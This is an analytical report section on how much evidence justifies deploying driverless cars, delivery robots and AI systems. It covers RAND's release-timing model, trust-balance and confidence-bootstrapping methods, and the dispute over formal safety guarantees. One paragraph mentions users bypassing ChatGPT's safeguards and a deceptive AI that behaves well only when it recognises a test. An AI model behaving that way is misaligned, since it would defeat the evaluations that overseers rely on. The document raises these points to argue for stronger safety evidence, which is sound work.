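Nidhi Kalra and David Groves put numbers on this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for RAND. They compared a policy of selling driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures they modelled:

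| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | about 90% safer |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves compared early and late release of self-driving cars in 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. They assumed that cars improve faster when they drive more, so in their model the early cars become 90% safer by 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale.

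The agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 500 come from the same model. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation and supervised test cars, waiting would cost less. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, at the time. RAND says that he had no influence on the report.)

Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because one bad crash could turn the public against the industry. Surveys suggest that people want far more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people what levels of traffic risk they would accept, some for human-driven vehicles and others for self-driving ones. The answers implied that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe.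 That means 75% to 80% less risk, which is close to RAND's middle policy. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet the first standard but not the second.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody could tell whether a new car was 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock's method implies that a fleet that really was 10% safer would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it was safer at all. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that no accepted way existed to check whether a car had reached such a threshold.

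A developer who aims for 10% safer could therefore release a car that is 50% more dangerous. The harm would depend mostly on how many of the cars are on the road. If they drove 1% of American miles, they would cause about 185 more deaths a year than the roughly 370 that human drivers would cause over the same distance. A month or two of deaths would usually be enough to reveal the problem. If they drove 80% of miles, they would cause almost 15,000 more deaths a year than human drivers. In RAND's example, few of the cars are on the road at first because drivers take 40 years to switch. The argument is much weaker for software that a company can send to millions of users overnight.

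### When the safety level is itself uncertain

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, object that Kalra and Groves treated the car's safety at release as known. In practice, developers can learn how safe the car is only through wide use, which is hard to justify until they know.

In their example, a developer has 10 billion miles of simulation, built from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Simulation can replay a recorded hazard thousands of times, but it is unlikely to include one that nobody has seen. Suppose there are 20 kinds of potentially fatal hazard, and each turns up once per 100 million miles. On average, about seven kinds would be missing from the recorded data, and together they would turn up once every 14 million miles. A car that handled every recorded hazard perfectly but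 crashed fatally on all the missing ones would have over six times the death rate of human drivers.

Koopman and Wagner would still allow a release under four conditions, which they call a "positive trust balance". The developer must test and analyse the car as far as practicable, and the results must support a reasonable expectation that it is safe enough. The engineering must be rigorous, which rules out shortcuts such as training the car on data reserved for safety checks. After release, the developer must monitor the cars and respond to every incident, including near misses, without waiting for deaths to accumulate. The developer must also have a strong and open safety culture. It cannot set a low standard at release because updates will fix the problems later, and it must separately decide that even a small pilot is safe enough before starting it.

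Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a delivery robot would hit a pedestrian on 3 trips in 100,000, and near misses are 100 times as common. In its first 1,000 trips, it has a 3% chance of a collision but a 95% chance of at least one near miss. But some failures give no such warning, such as Cruise's software fault, which appeared only after a collision had happened.

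The framework is sensible but hard to enforce, because it contains no numbers and outsiders can't easily judge a company's safety culture. Cruise might have seemed to meet all four conditions until its staff failed to tell regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

"Expected" safety also needs care, because the expectation must include the possibility that the assessment is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a claim that a system has at most one accident in 10 million missions. The assessor is 90% sure of this, but if the claim is false, the accident rate could be 1 in 100. The average risk is then

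0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is about 1 in 1,000, or ten thousand times the claimed figure. Some doubt is reasonable even after an expensive review. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an assessment can be.

Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that would hold even if the main claim were false. If other evidence shows that the rate could not exceed 1 in 10,000 even then, the average risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. Raising confidence in the main claim from 90% to 99% would only lower it to about 1 in 10,000. A developer with limited time may therefore reduce risk more by limiting the damage from a wrong assessment, for instance with a speed limiter, than by collecting more evidence that the assessment is right.

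### Confidence bootstrapping

Many developers start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast developers can safely add vehicles. Their method, confidence bootstrapping, estimates the chance of getting through the next stage without an accident, which takes far less evidence than showing that the failure rate is below some tiny number.

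The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states one belief, the probability P that the system is free of faults that could cause the accident, or so nearly free that they make no difference over the period. Suppose the system has completed T trips without an accident, and the next stage has k × T trips. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first T trips. Then

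chance of an accident in the next stage = (1 − P)(x − xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes an accident most likely. A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one will probably survive the next stage too, so the worst value lies in between. With P = 80% and k = 3, the worst x is about 0.6 and the chance of an accident is about 10%.

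The next table gives the P that an assessor needs for three levels of confidence.

| Size of the next stage | For a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times all past operation | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| equal to it | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| one fifth of it | 26% | 50% | 86% |

In the top row, the final confidence is barely higher than the starting belief. A clean record raises confidence much more when the next stage is small.

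A growing fleet also uses up its allowance quickly. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95% confidence. That allowance would last the same five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if ten vehicles joined every month. If three joined each month for the first year and ten each month after that, it would last about 15 months.

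#### An example with a stopping rule

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on pavements, with each robot making 1,000 trips a month. The company is 80% sure that the total risk of hitting a pedestrian in the first 64,000 trips is negligible. A collision causes $50,000 of harm on average, and the company will stop every robot after the first collision.

| Month | Robots | Trips this month | Earlier trips without a collision | Highest chance of a collision |
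|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 12 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 48 | 48,000 | 16,000 | 10% |

From the second month, the expected harm is at most about $5,000 a month (10% of $50,000). This limit depends on the stopping rule. If reports took a week to arrive, a faulty fleet could injure several people before anyone stopped it.

The first month is the hardest to justify because there is no record yet. An attendant who prevents at least half of the collisions would reduce the chance of a collision to 10%. The company must then count each prevented collision as a failure by the robot, or the second month's calculation would be wrong.

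After a single collision, the programme cannot continue as planned, because the collision refutes the belief behind it. Bishop and colleagues consider this rule reasonable early on, because a car expected to have one serious accident in 100 million kilometres has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one in its first 100,000. The rule is too strict for a large, mature fleet, in which even good cars will eventually crash. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change.

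Now suppose the robots carry a toxic chemical, and one failure could kill 1,000 people. A 10% chance of failure would mean 100 expected deaths in a month, and the stopping rule wouldn't help because the first failure would already be the disaster. If the company will accept only a 1 in a million chance of release in the next stage, a million safe trips would justify only 12 more. To justify another million, the company would have had to be 99.9996% sure at the start that the robots would never fail in this way. Confidence bootstrapping therefore can't justify a useful number of trips here. The company needs a different kind of evidence, or it could have the robots carry too little of the chemical to kill anyone.

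### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want a formal guarantee before anyone deploys an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Using the world model, a verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

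Some researchers argue that testing cannot show that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. These researchers compare AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers still work with estimates and safety margins.

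In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. But drug trials provide statistical limits on fairly common harms, not proofs about rare ones, so the comparison supports a weaker requirement than a formal guarantee.

#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

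Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only programming errors. By one analysis, such errors account for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would not reduce the other 80%.

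Proofs about living things are even harder. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody can measure their starting state in enough detail. Hatfield-Dodds also says, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that proofs about biology are so far beyond current science that he has trouble describing the gap.

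Dalrymple and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. Every safety method makes assumptions about the world, they say, and a world model at least states them openly. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

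If ε is 1 in 10,000, this gives 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Long plans therefore need an extremely accurate model, and someone has to estimate ε from data, which is hard because the events are rare.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) that a world model does not have to be exact. It can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and a proof that relies only on that bound will hold as long as the bound does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in a wide range.

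However, wide ranges can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and might run into the path at 3 metres per second. The car then has 0.67 seconds to stop. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard, it can stop in time only from about 12 kilometres per hour or less. A car with this guarantee would have to keep to that speed on every street with people on the pavement. To let it drive at a normal speed, its designers must assume that pedestrians rarely run into the road, and that assumption comes from data.

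Hatfield-Dodds answered Ammann in the comments on her post. He thinks formal guarantees suit closed, well-understood settings, and complains that advocates use those settings to show that the idea is feasible but use general AI to show that it is important. He doubts that useful models of this kind are possible for open settings, and wants to see a working demonstration. He also says that monitoring a system in service, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last claim goes too far, because a proof can be correct while its assumptions fail, as with the verified car controller, and an operator would need monitoring to find that out.

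The advocates' best reply is to narrow the claim. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, wrote in the same discussion that a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a verified "gatekeeper" would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. He wrote that nobody expects software to work out which sequences are safe. This scheme needs no model of the human body. The guarantee would cover whether the machine obeys the list, while people would remain responsible for the list's contents and for preventing hardware tampering.

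*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn world models whose errors can be measured and whose predictions a verifier can check. The paper sets out a research programme and cites early results on parts of it, but offers no guarantee for a system that deals with the public. AI can now write verified software, such as the file-compression program of April 2026, so proofs are getting easier to produce. The main remaining obstacles are therefore the world model and the specification.

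The critics are right about chatbots and other systems whose effects depend on what people do with the output. No formal guarantee is available for these systems now, so a rule requiring one would amount to a ban. Some people may want a ban for the most dangerous systems, but they should argue for it directly. A formal guarantee is a reasonable demand for a machine with a narrow, engineered interface, such as a DNA synthesiser.

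### Matching the evidence to the decision

The table below lists seven decisions, roughly from least to most demanding, and the minimum evidence each needs. It is this report's own synthesis of the evidence on uncertified improvements, not a published standard.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Worst harm | When failures show | Who bears the risk | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
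| Choose what to develop | Yes | Wasted money | In later tests | Developer | A better tail estimate |
| Rank candidates | Yes | A worse candidate goes forward | In later tests | Developer | Paired differences on fresh cases |
| Run the system without giving it control | Yes | Small, if nobody acts on its output | When outcomes arrive | Mostly the developer | A check that its output cannot reach users or equipment |
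| Supervised pilot | Mostly | An accident that the supervisor misses | Within hours or days | Staff, users and bystanders | Tests of the system and supervisor together, an exposure limit and a stopping rule |
| Replace a worse system | Usually, if the old one stays ready | A new kind of serious failure | Over weeks or months | People who already depend on the old system | A fair comparison with current practice, and a search for new kinds of failure |
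| Remove supervision | Partly | Repeated deaths or injuries | Often after someone is hurt | The public | Evidence about the system alone, limits on the more common harms, staged growth and an independent review |
| Irreversible or very large-scale use | No | Catastrophe | Possibly too late | Everyone, including people who never agreed | A certificate whose assumptions outsiders can check, or a physical limit on the harm |

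If a decision fits several rows, the most demanding one should apply. A trial of the toxic-chemical robots with an attendant belongs in the last row rather than with supervised pilots, because a single failure could kill 1,000 people. A company's internal use of a powerful AI model under monitoring also belongs there if the model could do lasting damage before anyone intervened. Anthropic tried to show a limit on the harm by arguing that its models were not yet capable of such damage, but the argument rests on judgement and so does not meet the last row's standard.

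The same evidence about a new system can justify replacing one existing system but not another. Suppose a new hospital system has a 90% chance of causing 40 deaths a year and a 10% chance of causing 300, so the expected number is 66 a year. That is a good reason to replace a system that causes 100 deaths a year, but not one that causes 50.

Fast detection can then change the answer again. If the hospital would notice the bad case within a month and switch back to the system that causes 50 deaths, the expected number of deaths in the first year falls to about 43. Replacing even the better of the two old systems now makes sense because a mistake would do less harm, although the hospital has learned nothing more about the new system. This works only if staff can still use the old system, so a hospital that dismantles it on the first day loses most of the benefit.

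Who should bear a risk and who should limit it are judgements about fairness, which better estimates of expected deaths would not settle. Unlike a patient who joins a trial, a pedestrian near a driverless car has not agreed to the risk. When the developer profits and strangers bear the risk, someone other than the developer should set the exposure limit and have the power to enforce it.

Expanding a deployment can also move a decision down the table without anyone noticing. A fault in one of ten test cars will probably injure a few people at most, but the same fault in a million cars can appear everywhere on the same day. An operator who approves a pilot should therefore fix the number of vehicles or users in advance and treat any increase as a new decision. Otherwise, a series of small, individually reasonable expansions could lead to large-scale use that nobody approved.
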